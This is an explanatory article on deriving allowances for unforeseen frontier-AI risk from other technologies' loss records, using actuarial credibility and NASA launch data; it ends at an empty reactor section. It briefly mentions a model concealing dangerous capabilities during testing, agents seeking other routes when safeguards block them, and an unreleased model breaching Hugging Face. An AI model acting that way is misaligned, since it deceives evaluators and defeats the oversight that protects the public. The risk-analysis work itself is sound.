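# Using other technologies' loss histories to allow for unforeseen AI risk

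## What an allowance for unforeseen risk is

An allowance for unforeseen risk is the amount an assessor adds to a risk estimate to cover harms that the assessment missed or underestimated. Engineers, banks and insurers all use some form of allowance, usually based on past losses. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have few losses of their own to use, but they could draw on loss histories from other fields, such as rockets, reactors or cyber insurance.

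Suppose a company wants an AI system to run a chemical plant. Its engineers list every way they can think of that the system could cause a serious accident, estimate the probability of each, and get a total of 1 in 1,000 a year. That is a fifth of the regulator's limit of 1 in 200 a year, but it covers only the accidents the engineers thought of. How much of the gap between the estimate and the limit should the company reserve for accidents that are not on the list?

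The 1 in 1,000 is the *known risk*: the part of the risk that comes from scenarios someone has listed and estimated. Whatever the company adds for the rest is the *allowance*. The *safety margin* is the gap it keeps between the known risk and the limit, here 4 in 1,000, and the allowance has to fit inside it. It is often convenient to state the allowance as a multiple of the known risk, the *margin ratio*. With known risk $K$, margin ratio $r$ and limit $L$, the plant passes if

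$$K(1 + r) \le L.$$

For this plant, that means a ratio of 4 or less. At a ratio of 1, the total risk is 2 in 1,000, well below the limit. At a ratio of 9, the total is 1 in 100, twice the limit, and the engineers would have to halve the known risk to 1 in 2,000 before the plant could open.

A value for $r$ can come from a *loss history*, which is a record of failures and of the amount of use, or *exposure*, in which they occurred. For example, the engineers of an older control technology might also have put its risk at 1 in 1,000 a year. Over 2,000 plant-years, they would have expected 2 accidents. If 8 happened, the excess of 6 over the predicted 2 gives a ratio of 3, though with counts this small, a good deal of that could be luck. If the company borrows this ratio, using the older technology as its *analogue*, its total becomes 4 in 1,000 and the plant passes. With a different analogue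 that had 20 accidents over the same exposure, the ratio is 9 and the plant fails, even though the AI system is the same. The example is invented, but NASA has studied ratios of this kind for spaceflight.

The drawback of multiplying is that if the engineers repair a listed fault and halve the known risk, the formula also halves the allowance, even though the unlisted faults remain. With a ratio of 3 and the known risk now at 0.5 in 1,000, the company would report a total of 2 in 1,000, but the true total is 3.5 in 1,000 if the unlisted risk is still 3 in 1,000. A fixed allowance avoids this problem, but someone has to justify its size.

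### Likelihood, tolerance and omission

Arguments about AI risk often confuse how likely a harm is, how much harm people should tolerate, and how much to raise an estimate to account for risks it leaves out. Standard risk management already separates the first two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of a harm, from risk evaluation, which decides whether the result is acceptable. The third, the allowance for unforeseen risk, is part of risk analysis because it is a claim about how much risk there is. Someone who would accept a 1 in 50 chance of disaster therefore needs the same allowance as someone who would accept almost none.

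A tolerance, by contrast, is a decision about how much risk to accept. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025 version) includes an example taken from another framework, a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The draft is a template for a hypothetical developer, written by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The 10% limit does not help a developer who has estimated the chance at 4% decide whether to write down 4%, 8% or 20%.

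Confusing these questions can lead to unforeseen risk being allowed for twice or not at all. A regulator who distrusts developers' estimates may set the limit at 1 in 200 when it would tolerate 1 in 50, and a developer who then adds a full allowance counts the same doubt twice. Or the regulator may set the limit at exactly what it will tolerate while the developer assumes that such a strict limit already includes a margin, so neither allows for unforeseen risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that risk thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. This puts the allowance in the limit instead of the risk estimate, which is fine as long as outsiders can see how much of the threshold is tolerance and how much is margin.

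### Why frontier AI cannot yet rely on its own record

Operators of a mature technology have less need to borrow other technologies' loss histories. They can compare the failures their assessors predicted with the failures that happened, and correct the next estimate. A new technology lacks the record to do this, and even an accident-free record takes a long time to become informative. If accidents strike independently with probability $p$ each year, the chance of seeing none in $n$ years of operation is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out an annual rate of 1 in 200 with 95% confidence, that chance must fall below 5%, which takes about 600 accident-free years. For 1 in 1,000 it takes about 3,000. A fleet of 1,200 plants could collect 600 years of operation in six months, but the calculation holds only if the plants fail independently of one another. Copies of one AI model don't meet that condition, because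 they share whatever faults the model has.

Frontier models do not stay at the frontier for long. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for such models named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced on the European market. Their statement opens the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, thirteen months later, OpenAI had determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. Two years of careful incident data on o3 would describe a predecessor of Astra, and much of what an allowance for Astra would have to cover is the change between the two systems.

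Reporting is also patchy. According to a recital in the EU chapter, the information leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff triage a potential incident, decide whether it qualifies as a safety incident, and then check it against the criteria for external reporting. An outsider who counts reports is therefore counting only what a developer noticed, classified as a safety incident and judged reportable. Some incidents do become public, such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model. To turn a count into a rate, the outsider also needs a measure of exposure, such as the number of times people ran an AI agent, which an incident report need not include.

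For the worst harms, a record would come too late even if every incident were reported. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning gradually from accidents, which would not be possible with an irreversible or global harm. They also note that a model might conceal a dangerous capability during testing. A clean test record would then be worse than no record, because it would lower the risk estimate for a model whose estimate should be higher.

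### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

European rules already call for a margin. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", and the chairs drafted it assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a company that signs the code must normally define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. It must base the tiers on what the model can do, though it may add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must lie beyond anything the model has reached. The company must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why using them that way keeps the risk acceptable. It must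 apply these criteria to the model while "incorporating a safety margin". If it finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars it from going ahead until it has reduced the risk.

The margin must be "appropriate" to the risk. It must also take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk (a model may gain capabilities after the tests), in the safeguards (people may circumvent them or switch them off) and in the assessments. For assessments, the drafters give the examples of under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

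That last phrase comes close to describing the calculation with the 8 accidents. An assessor applying it would ask how often assessments like this one had turned out too low, and by how much. But the measure gives no number or method, and it does not specify which assessments count as similar. These could be limited to earlier evaluations of AI models, which closely match the new case but have hardly any outcomes to check against. They could also include risk assessments of reactors and rockets, which have known outcomes but match the new case less well.

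A ratio of 3 from accident counts can multiply a probability, but it cannot multiply a capability tier or a risk estimate expressed as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", which Measure 3.4 allows. Developers also have no agreed practice to follow. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts have reached no consensus on what it is. They also discuss probabilistic risk assessment, a method reactor engineers developed that lists accident scenarios and adds up their probabilities. They observe that it assumes an assessor can identify most ways of failing in advance, and general-purpose AI in open-ended use does not fit that assumption well. If they are right, a list of AI scenarios probably leaves out more than a list for a reactor does, and the allowance should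 be larger, though their argument does not show by how much.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to give details of its safety margins in a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office before placing a model on the market. There may therefore be figures that the public has not seen.

### Margins in developers' own frameworks

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the European code. In announcing it on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Axios reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to applying "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Its one example is that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even with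 no direct evidence that they had. It also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

These are real margins, and they can burden a developer, since a model over the threshold may need heavier safeguards. But they are rules about the burden of proof. OpenAI attaches no figure to them where it sets them out, and does not tie them to any record of how earlier judgements of the same kind turned out. Such a record could show how many of the models a developer once placed below a threshold later proved to be above it.

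Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closer to borrowing, and even uses the term "reference class", which forecasters use for the set of past cases from which they take a rate for a new one. For each new model, Meta identifies comparable AI models, its own and other companies', and uses them to anticipate risks and decide which assessments to run. It also considers reported incidents from other relevant models when it judges the risk left after safeguards. But it looks only at other AI systems, whose records are about as short as its own, and the framework does not describe taking a failure rate from them.

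METR's template follows the code's wording on margins almost clause by clause. For under-elicitation, METR suggests a margin "perhaps based on historical precedent" but gives no figure. Developers may also set out their reasoning outside their main policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, provides for separate Risk Reports and external review of them.

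The broadest survey of these documents gives little reason to expect worked-out margins elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, which are the risks an allowance is meant to cover. All of them scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Because a safety margin is the distance from a limit, a developer without a measurable limit can't measure its margin.

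Those scores describe written commitments as of late 2025, and the documents change quickly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with Measure 4.1. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced those versions, and OpenAI has begun rewriting its own.

None of OpenAI's passages on margins, Meta's account of how it assesses risk, or METR's template derives a margin from losses in another industry. Another developer may do so, perhaps in a Model Report that only the AI Office has read, but on the public evidence the practice is still mostly a proposal among AI developers. Insurers already use it because they have to price AI cover before there are enough claims to base the price on.

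## How one technology's losses become another's allowance

An assessor who has chosen an analogue can take one of three things from its loss history. A *loss rate* is the number of losses per unit of exposure, such as 4 accidents per 1,000 plant-years. A *forecast error* is the number of actual losses divided by the number assessors predicted. The *shape of the severity distribution* describes how common large losses are compared with small ones. Borrowing each of these assumes a different similarity between the two technologies, so an analogue that is useless as a source for one may still be useful for another.

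### Rates, forecast errors and severities

A loss history includes accidents that nobody foresaw, so a rate borrowed from it serves as an estimate of the AI system's total risk. Subtracting the known risk leaves the allowance for unforeseen risk. If an older control technology had 4 accidents per 1,000 plant-years, and the risks engineers have listed for the AI system add up to 1 per 1,000, the allowance is 3 per 1,000. This assumes that a year of running the plant is about as dangerous under either technology. It also requires a unit of exposure that means the same thing for both technologies. For example, there is no obvious way to convert accidents per rocket launch into accidents per agent run (one task carried out by an AI agent).

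A forecast error is a ratio with no units, so it avoids this problem. In the earlier plant example, engineers predicted 2 accidents and 8 happened, an error of 4 (the margin ratio of 3, plus 1). Suppose a developer estimates that its agent will cause a serious loss once in a million runs. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 in a million, without anyone having to decide how many runs equal a plant-year. The estimate also reflects what the developer's engineers know about the agent, including its safeguards, so the factor of 4 only has to cover what they missed or underrated.

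A forecast error can therefore carry over between technologies with very different hazards if people assessed them in similar ways and with similar thoroughness. This condition can easily fail. If the AI assessors have already raised their estimates because of the older failures, multiplying by 4 corrects for the same mistake twice. If their list of scenarios leaves out more than the older one did, 4 is too low. The older predictions must also date from before the accidents, because estimates revised afterwards would make the original forecasts look more accurate than they were.

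Borrowing severities from another technology assumes only that, once something goes wrong, the costs are distributed similarly. A deleted customer database may cost its owner much the same whether an AI agent or a careless contractor deleted it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach to insuring AI agents. Agents have no history of closed claims yet, so the paper uses outside evidence for the kinds and sizes of loss, and estimates the chance of a failure from logs of what agents did. The assumption is less plausible if an agent can do more damage than a contractor before anyone stops it.

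The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013) sets out how American actuaries should choose outside records. Data count as "relevant experience" if the actuary judges that they predict the quantity under study. They should resemble the new risk in characteristics such as frequency, severity and coverage. If they don't, and the actuary cannot adjust them to fit, the actuary should not use them. If there is no relevant experience, the actuary uses professional judgement and whatever record the new risk has.

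The standard does not bind AI developers, but it is a useful test. On a strict reading, reactor accident rates are not relevant experience for an AI agent, but the errors in reactor risk assessments might be, if the aim is to estimate how far engineers underestimate the risk of complicated new systems. Whether those errors are relevant is still a judgement, and the standard gives no numerical test for it.

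### Blending a borrowed rate with a system's own record

After a new system has been in use for a while, the assessor has two rates, the borrowed one and the system's own. Actuaries combine them with a credibility weight $Z$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{own rate} + (1-Z) \times \text{borrowed rate}.$$

American insurers used formulas like this for decades, with good results, before anyone had a satisfactory general proof. *Experience Rating and Credibility* (Bühlmann, 1965) gives a short derivation of the weight that doesn't assume any particular probability distribution.

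Take a family of technologies, each with its own true loss rate. Let $m$ be the average of the true rates and $w$ their variance from one technology to the next. Even a technology with a constant true rate has lucky and unlucky periods, so let $v$ be the variance of losses in a single unit of exposure, averaged over the family. After $n$ units, the new system's observed rate differs from its true rate by noise with variance $v/n$. If the assessor puts weight $Z$ on the observed rate and $1-Z$ on $m$, the expected squared error is

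$$Z^2\,\frac{v}{n} + (1-Z)^2\,w.$$

The first term is the cost of trusting a noisy record. The second is the cost of trusting a family average that the new system may not match. The total is smallest when $Zv/n = (1-Z)w$, which gives

$$Z = \frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad k = \frac{v}{w}.$$

Here $k$ is the amount of exposure at which the system's own record gets the same weight as the borrowed rate. A large $k$ means that individual records are noisy or that members of the family are very similar, and both are good reasons to rely on the family.

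A Bayesian calculation gives the same answer. Suppose losses arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and the assessor describes the likely values of that rate, before seeing any data, with a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities. The distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its mean is $\alpha/\beta$. After $x$ losses in $n$ units, Bayes' theorem gives a new gamma distribution whose mean is

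$$\frac{\alpha+x}{\beta+n} = \frac{n}{n+\beta}\cdot\frac{x}{n} + \frac{\beta}{n+\beta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

This is Bühlmann's formula with $k=\beta$. The variances give the same value of $k$, since $v=\alpha/\beta$ and $w=\alpha/\beta^2$, so $v/w=\beta$. Borrowing a rate is therefore equivalent to having already observed $\alpha$ losses in $\beta$ units of exposure.

For example, suppose the borrowed rate is 4 losses per 1,000 units and $k$ is 500, which is like having seen 2 losses in 500 units. The new system has had 6 losses in 250 units, a rate of 24 per 1,000. Then $Z = 250/750 = 1/3$, and the blended rate is $(2+6)/(500+250)$, or 10.7 per 1,000. If the listed scenarios account for 2 per 1,000, the allowance is 8.7 per 1,000. If the system had instead gone 250 units without a loss, the blended rate would be $2/750$, or 2.7 per 1,000, and the allowance would be 0.7 per 1,000.

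The figure of 10.7 looks more precise than it is. The gamma distribution behind it puts 95% of its probability between about 4.6 and 19.2 per 1,000, but someone who computes only $Z$ won't see that range. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026), a paper on commercial insurance, criticises the standard method because it gives no uncertainty for its weight. Even the range of 4.6 to 19.2 is calculated with $k$ fixed at 500.

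### Where k comes from

With the same 6 losses and the same borrowed rate, a $k$ of 50 would give a blended rate of 20.7 per 1,000, and a $k$ of 5,000 would give 5.0. The blended rate therefore depends heavily on $k$, which cannot be estimated from the new system's own record.

Actuaries estimate $k$ from the records of several classes of risk. To get $v$, they average the within-class noise across the classes. To get $w$, they measure how far apart the class averages are and subtract the spread that noise alone would produce. Two exercises in *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, show how fragile these estimates are. In one, a policyholder has 0, 1 and 0 claims in three years and another has 2, 1 and 2. Their averages are far apart compared with the noise, so $k$ is only 3/7 of a year, and three years of a policyholder's own claims get a weight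 of 7/8. In the other, one policyholder has 3, 0 and 0 claims and the other has 3, 0 and 3. The noise is now so large that subtracting its effect leaves an impossible variance of −0.5 between the policyholders.

An assessor who replaces the negative number with zero gets an infinite $k$ and a $Z$ of zero. The system's own record then has no influence, no matter how long it is or how many losses it contains.

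This happens often when there are only a few cases to compare. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they pool clinical trials to estimate how much a treatment's effect varies between them. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) reports that classical methods frequently fail to identify that variation with 2 to 4 studies, and *Generalized inferential models for meta-analyses based on few studies* (2019) describes getting a reliable estimate as a challenge even with 7. Statisticians can start from a prior guess at the variation, but *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) reports that there is no consensus on how to choose one, and the guess matters more when there are fewer studies.

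An assessor with too little data can also borrow an estimate of variation from similar cases. In genetics, *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) does this when a relationship between a gene variant and a protein has too few studies, using the typical variation from many similar relationships that researchers have measured repeatedly. Someone assessing AI could try borrowing the typical variation in losses from many older technologies, but would first have to decide which technologies to include (the reference class problem).

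Driverless cars show how slowly a record gains weight, even when the cases being compared are similar. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied a version of Bühlmann's method for unequal exposures to 648 crashes of Waymo cars in four American cities over about 116 million miles. Austin's record, with 7 million miles, got a weight of 0.12. Phoenix's, with 47 million miles, still got only 0.46, which implies a $k$ of about 56 million miles. The method therefore raised the estimate for Phoenix from the observed 2.9 crashes per million miles to 4.4, closer to the four-city average of 5.6.

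Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar streets and traffic, but found no reliable improvement. In simulations where similarity did matter, it took about twelve cities to detect the benefit reliably, so more miles in the same four cities would not settle how best to borrow information between them. All four real cities had the same operator and broadly the same technology, which makes them far more uniform than rockets, reactors and software.

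### When there have been no losses

For a system with no recorded losses, the usual shortcut is the *rule of three*. If $n$ independent trials produce no losses, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a loss per trial is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The rule approximates the earlier calculation, which gave 600 accident-free years for an annual risk of 1 in 200. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for $n$ above 30 to surgeons, some of whom were reporting zero deaths from new procedures.

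The bound doesn't use evidence from elsewhere, and adding such evidence can change it a great deal. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. The paper then uses the old agent's rate as a prior, giving it the same weight as data from 28 patients. With that prior, the estimated risk was 0.022% and the 95% bound was 0.11%.

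The 167 patients outweigh the borrowed 28, so the estimate falls to about a seventh of the old agent's rate. With a borrowed weight of 5,000 patients, the same clean record would have left the estimate close to 0.15%. An assessor who borrows a rate for an AI system with no losses should therefore report the weight along with the result, because a short clean record can remove most of the allowance when the weight is low.

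Upper bounds also don't add up the way estimates do. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of them compounds the pessimism. Suppose a developer has seen none of ten listed kinds of loss in 1,000 independent runs. The upper bound for each kind is 0.3%, and adding the ten bounds gives 3%. But because none of those runs had a loss of any listed kind, the bound for all ten together is still 0.3%.

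### What the two records must have in common

The calculations above depend on exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, the assessor has no reason to expect the new case to be safer or more dangerous than the average borrowed case. The cases can still differ, and the formula allows for this through $w$. But someone who thinks AI agents are riskier than ordinary software, because an agent can look for another route when a safeguard blocks it, does have such a reason. They should raise the borrowed rate before blending, but the formula doesn't give the size of the increase.

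The rate must also stay stable. In 1965, Bühlmann observed that nearly all actuarial work let risks differ from one another but required each risk to stay the same over time, and he suggested studying trends. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* points out that the standard method still gives a five-year claims history uniform weight, even if the risk changed two years ago. For driverless cars, Jang treats each software release as an abrupt change in the risk. If a developer replaced its model after 200 of the 250 units in the example, only the last 50 units would clearly describe the current system, and $Z$ would fall from 1/3 to 1/11.

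Exposure has to be comparable within a loss record as well as between records, but one agent run may summarise a document while another moves money between accounts. Xu and colleagues simulated a portfolio of insured agents and compared a single price per product with prices based on the customer, the task and the agent's actions. The single price was $17,000 to $20,000 per task too high for low-exposure customers and up to $55,000 too low for some financial users. A loss rate per run would mislead in the same way if a developer's early users did mostly harmless work.

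### When losses share a cause

Independence is the condition that AI systems are most likely to break, because every copy of a model has the same faults and may receive the same bad update on the same day. Bühlmann noted that his derivation survives without independence if one replaces the noise term $v/n$ with whatever function of $n$ is correct. If every pair of units has the same correlation $\rho$, the noise becomes $(v/n)\,(1+(n-1)\rho)$, and the record is worth only

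$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent units, its *effective* $n$. In the worked example, a correlation of just 0.01 reduces 250 units to 72. The credibility weight drops from 1/3 to 1/8 and the blended rate from 10.7 to 6.5 per 1,000, because the six losses could have come from one bad week. At that correlation the effective $n$ can never exceed 100, even if the developer logs a billion runs.

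The lower estimate does not justify less caution, because a shared cause that makes the record less informative can also make many losses arrive together. Xu and colleagues show that as an insurer's number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches $q(1-q)(S-I)^2$, where $q$ is the chance of a failure that hits every customer in the same period, and $S$ and $I$ are the average losses per customer with and without such a failure. If losses were independent, the variance would approach zero.

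Suppose a shared failure happens one year in 50 and raises that year's average loss per customer from $1,000 to $51,000. The long-run average is $2,000 a year, but the standard deviation is about $7,000 however many customers the insurer signs up. If the years are independent, a ten-year record has an 82% chance of containing no such failure, in which case its average is $1,000, half the long-run average.

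### Why short records understate heavy-tailed losses

The same error arises without any shared cause when a few very large losses make up most of the total. Suppose one loss in 1,000 costs $10 million and the rest cost $1,000 each, so that the true average is about $11,000. A record of 100 losses has a 90% chance of containing no large one, in which case its average is $1,000, an eleventh of the true figure. The other 10% of records have averages at least nine times the true figure. The errors cancel over many records, but an assessor usually has only one, and its average is probably too low.

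Actuaries often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds $x$ times the minimum is $x^{-\alpha}$. Here $\alpha$ is the *tail index*, which is unrelated to the gamma parameter above. At an index of 1, losses above any given size are twice as common as losses above double that size. Each doubling of size then adds the same amount to the average, so the average is infinite. Below 1, each doubling adds more than the last, so the average is also infinite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) collects published indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and between 1 and 2 for most major damage insurance, with some aircraft insurance at 1.

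The choice of analogue therefore greatly affects the estimated severity. If AI losses start at $1 million and cannot exceed $10 billion, an index of 0.65, borrowed from cyber risk, gives an average loss of about $70 million. An index of 1.5, from the middle of the range for damage insurance, gives about $3 million. A few dozen AI claims would rarely include the large losses that account for this difference.

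Any real loss has an upper limit, because there is only so much to destroy. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) uses this limit to estimate a "shadow" mean. The analyst sets the limit, fits a curve to the large losses on record, and computes the average the curve implies, including losses larger than any so far. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied the idea to deaths in wars and, when it included smaller conflicts, found a shadow mean almost three times the historical average. The result depends on the fitted curve holding beyond the data, which nobody can check until a larger war happens.

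Heavy tails also limit the credibility formula. At a tail index of 2 or below, the loss amounts have infinite variance, so neither $v$ nor $k$ is finite. An assessor can still use the formula for the *number* of losses and borrow their sizes separately, or can drop the most extreme losses. In his report, Bühlmann praises a paper in which Marcel Derron calculated how much more credible a Pareto-type record becomes without its largest claim. Excluding that claim is reasonable for an insurer that caps its payouts and can leave the rest of a huge loss to someone else, but an allowance for AI risk would have to cover the whole loss.

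## Rockets and reactors: predicted losses against actual losses

Engineers have estimated the risks of rockets and reactors in detail, and the accidents that followed are well documented, so the error in the estimates can be measured. A 2016 study for NASA by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, comes closest to a general method for turning such records into an allowance for unforeseen risk. They compared the known risks of several technologies with the risks that experience later revealed. They concluded that unforeseen risk is about one to ten times known risk, and that a margin ratio of 4 is typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience.

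NASA had reason to want such a number, because it required projects to hold reserves of mass, money and time but not a margin for risk. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reports to NASA and Congress, warned in its 2014 report that early flights of the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule could be significantly riskier than calculated, and called for "a healthy margin".

### The Space Shuttle

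The Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Two accidents are too few to show how its risk changed over time, so Teri Hamlin and colleagues used a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates risk from a list of accident scenarios. NASA had built this PRA after Columbia to try to cover every important source of risk. Hamlin's team put back the design faults that each earlier flight had carried and estimated that the first flight had an 8.3% chance, or 1 in 12, of losing its crew.

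Benjamin then estimated the risk that the same model would have given without the lessons of the two accidents. He took the two scenarios behind the accidents, debris hitting the orbiter during ascent and a catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, and used the much lower probabilities that NASA assigned after it had fixed the faults (1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500). That cut the known risk for the first flight to 2.4%, so the full risk was about 3.5 times the known risk. The study's main figure is for the 25th flight, Challenger's last, when the full risk was about 5 times the known risk, a margin ratio of 4. By the 87th flight, the full risk was about 3 times the known risk.

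The factor of 5 is therefore a ratio between two outputs of one model, and nobody made the lower forecast before Challenger. The forecasts people did make then differed widely. In 1982 the J. H. Wiggins Company used engineering judgement to put the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax, who made more use of failure data, put it at about 1 in 35. The first forecast was roughly 80 to 800 times lower than the retrospective 1 in 12, and the second was about 3 times lower. A correction factor based on the Shuttle's forecast error could therefore be as low as 3 or as high as 800, depending on which forecast is used.

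The model also includes only the risks that engineers had discovered by the end of the programme. A fault that nobody found and that never caused an accident is missing from both figures, which would make the factor of 5 too low. Hindsight could make the factor too high, because an accident that has happened tends to look more probable than it was.

Engineers already knew about the dangers that caused both accidents: the rubber seals in the solid rocket motors could fail in the cold, and foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both, partly because earlier flights had gone well. Benjamin and colleagues think few dangers remained completely unknown, because much of the launch vehicle followed the older Titan rocket and NASA had tested the new parts, such as the heat tiles, extensively. The Shuttle's ratio therefore mostly measures misjudged probabilities, and is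 weak evidence about how much risk a list of scenarios leaves out.

### Early launches and later ones

Uncrewed rockets fail often enough for their failure rates to be estimated. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 launch systems from 1957 to 1999. Fifteen of these systems flew at least five times, and 21 of the 75 launches that made up the first five launches of each failed, or 28%. Across all 19 systems, 251 of 3,665 launches failed, or about 7%, so the early failure rate was about four times the overall rate.

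This compares new rockets with experienced ones, not predictions with outcomes. The factor also depends on how the analyst weights the rockets. Soyuz and the closely related Molniya accounted for 43% of all launches but only 5 of the 75 early ones. If each of the 14 systems that flew more than five times counts equally, the average failure rate falls from 27% in the first five launches to about 9% afterwards, a factor of 3.

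To get a margin ratio from such a record, the study has to separate the removal of unforeseen faults from ordinary progress on risks that engineers already knew about. It does this for three launch systems. For each, it calculates a running failure rate over spans of launches that contain ten failures. Atlas had its first ten failures in 19 flights, which gives an early rate of 53%. The study then estimates how much of the early rate came from known risks, apparently by extending the slow later part of the decline back to the first flight. For Soyuz and Molniya, the fitted curves start at 72% for all risks and 7.3% for known risks, so the total risk was about 10 times the known risk. For Atlas, it was about 3 times.

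Delta's predicted and actual losses were about equal. Its engineers started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Thor's failures had exposed most of the unforeseen faults before Delta first flew.

All three results are limited because nobody carried out a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for the earliest programmes. "Known risk" here means the failure rate that remained once the early faults were gone, which the study infers from the failures themselves. A developer who borrows the ratio would instead multiply an estimate made before the system had run at all. The two would be equivalent only if a good PRA before the first flight would have predicted the later failure rate.

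The early rate also depends on how many flights are counted. NASA (2014), in Volume 2 of its *System Safety Handbook*, notes that Delta's first flight failed and the next 22 succeeded. Delta's failure rate over its whole record is 5%. Its early rate is four times that (20%) if the first five flights are counted, but slightly lower (4%) if the first 23 are. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts obtained significantly higher and lower early rates from the same launch data. They defend the ten-failure rule by saying that they wanted to compare rockets with each other, and that the absolute level matters less for that purpose.

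Analysts must also decide what counts as one rocket, because the choice can change the failure rate. Titan IV, an American rocket that flew from 1989 to 2005, had 4 failures in 39 missions (10%). But Guarro (2014), in *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements*, points out that the name covers two versions with different solid motors and electronics. Excluding upper-stage failures, the first version failed in 2 of 22 missions (9%) and the second in none of 17.

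### How fast the risk fell

In all four launch systems, the Shuttle included, the total risk fell by half about every 40 flights. The fitted curves have the form

$$p(n) = p_0\,e^{-0.018\,n},$$

where $n$ is the number of flights so far and $p_0$ is the risk at the start. The risk halves after $\ln 2/0.018$, or about 39 flights. After 125 flights about a tenth is left. Known risks fell more slowly, halving after about 115 flights for the Shuttle and about 770 for Soyuz and Molniya.

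Benjamin and colleagues attribute the common rate to failure feedback, meaning that every programme removed the cause of a failure as soon as the failure exposed it. This can't be the whole explanation. At its fitted rates, Soyuz would have had about 20 failures in its first 40 flights, while the Shuttle had one accident in its first 40. If repairs after failures drove the improvement, Soyuz should have improved faster. Perhaps the Shuttle's engineers learned as much from near misses and inspections as the builders of Soyuz learned from failures, or perhaps the match is partly luck.

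The Shuttle's risk did not fall smoothly either. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. Later, to comply with a workplace-safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam. Foam applied with the new process shed more debris, which raised the total risk by about 80%. An assessor who assumed a smooth decline would have reduced the allowance for unforeseen risk just as the risk was rising.

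*Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) examined 795 American orbital flights from 1980 to 2015 and found 52 with launch-vehicle errors. Design errors and process errors, such as faulty assembly, accumulated at a roughly constant rate over the period. Go and colleagues attribute this to the mix of rockets, whose parts and flight profiles kept changing, and say that measuring improvement would require isolating particular vehicles. Each rocket may still have become safer as it flew, but the result suggests that lessons from one rocket help much less with the next. So an assessor who reduces an allowance as a system is used should restore at least part of it when the system changes substantially.

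### Core melts in nuclear reactors

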